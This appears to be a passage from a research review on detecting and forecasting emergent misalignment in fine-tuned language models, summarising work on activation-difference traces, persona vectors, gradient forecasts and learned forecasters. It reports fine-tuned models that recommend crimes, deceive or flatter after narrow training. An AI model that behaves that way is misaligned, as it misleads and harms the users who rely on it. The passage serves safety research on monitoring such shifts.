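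A jump in the log-probabilities would be harder to explain with a linear account, particularly in full fine-tuning, which has no adapter that could cause it. Evans's results show no such jump, though they cover only some models. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the gradient's size peaked, so a developer who monitored the gradients might get some warning before the answers changed.

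### Finding the change after training

A defender of the argument from small changes can reply that low-dimensional changes are easy to find. If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along one or a few directions, a developer can identify those directions by comparing activations before and after training, even without knowing which questions would reveal the new behaviour.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply. The researchers ran models on random web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then found the words that each average difference most resembled. They also added an amplified version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial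 advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and tripling one's risk.

An AI agent received these activation results and had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. The models included six with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. With the activation results and up to five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39%, even with fifty questions.

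For the misaligned models, however, an answer counted as correct if the agent recognised either what the training was about or that the advice was bad. Full marks also required the agent to notice that the model had become misaligned in general. So a developer could learn from the traces that a model had been trained on risky financial advice and still not know that it would recommend crimes to a bored user.

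The traces also depend on how narrow the training is. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training's purpose. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting to a topic that all the training examples share. The method is therefore likely to work better on narrow experiments than on the varied data that developers use in most post-training.

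### Forecasting misalignment before training

A forecast, unlike these comparisons, has to rely on the starting model and the training data. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, supplied one tool for this. Li and colleagues describe a persona vector as the difference between a model's activations under an evil system prompt and under a kind one. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models broadly along such vectors. Developers can compute the vectors before training, so they could in principle use them to identify which traits a dataset is likely to strengthen.

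Li and colleagues tested a simpler predictor, the distance between a test question's activations in the starting model and the average activations for the training questions. They used six models and four datasets in twelve combinations, with 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

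This correlation makes individual questions look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to twenty questions. They also reported the layer that worked best for each model, though many layers gave similar results. More importantly, the distance depends only on the questions, so good and bad medical advice in answer to the same questions would give the same distances. The method can therefore forecast where misalignment will be worst, but not whether it will occur.

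Distance also barely predicted the effects of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question produced average scores that differed by 51 to 74 points out of 100. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions predicted these differences better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but a developer can only fit it after training. Zhang and colleagues tested a method with the same limitation. It used activations from before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions, but it had to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

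Nadaf also tested first-order theory more directly. For a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Combining the gradient of this margin with the first training step gives a forecast of how the margin will change. Across 75 groups of questions, the forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 steps.

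Much of this success came from questions whose margins move easily whatever the training data. Ordinary chat data pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than insecure code did. Insecure code had a consistently stronger effect than the same code in an educational setting, but only by about 7%. When the fine-tuned models wrote their own answers, this difference disappeared or reversed, with misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for educational code. So the gradients predicted which log-probabilities would move most, but not which dataset would produce more misaligned answers.

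In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the rates themselves. They averaged the starting model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its activations on test questions and recorded its answers. This took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. In the first four rows, researchers had designed the training data to create a hidden preference for the thing named.

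| Measured behaviour | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda as favourite animal | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Names the UK as favourite place | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Names Reagan as favourite leader | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Names New York City as favourite place | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe answers, after training on insecure code | 40.8% | 45.4% | 44.9% |
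| Unsafe answers, after training on secure code | 40.8% | 47.9% | 45.1% |

The forecast got the direction right in five of the six cases, but it greatly underestimated the preference for Reagan and was badly wrong about New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and used the one that gave the best result. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, a developer could not choose the multiple this way before training.

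In the broadest test so far, described in *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Without using gradients or activations, a forecaster estimated how likely each dataset was to make each failure more common in a given model. For the final test, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so that both the model and the data would be new to the forecaster.

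In their best method, a language model read samples of the training data and rated how strongly and broadly they encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already showed it. Given one case where a failure increased and one where it did not, the method ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Leading language models that made the forecast directly were right between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

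This method does predict failures in advance, including on unfamiliar models and datasets. But it draws mostly on reading the data and on experience with other fine-tuned models, and it does not rely on the update being small, so it gives little support to the idea that developers can forecast misalignment from the mathematics of small changes. It also covers only SFT on 1,000 examples and measures failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

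The target model's behaviour before training was a poor guide. Its existing failure rate, used alone, ranked cases correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found something similar after changing how the pretraining data portrayed AI. Some of the resulting models were much less misaligned to begin with, but all became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. What a model has learned may matter more than how well it behaves. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in an artificial setting with six tasks, that misalignment spread further between subjects when the starting model had learned the task well.

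All these forecasts are for traits that someone chose to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, and testing this on kinds of failure the forecaster has never seen, but they have not yet done so. Even a correct forecast of the overall misalignment rate can leave the kind of misalignment unknown. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in different ways.
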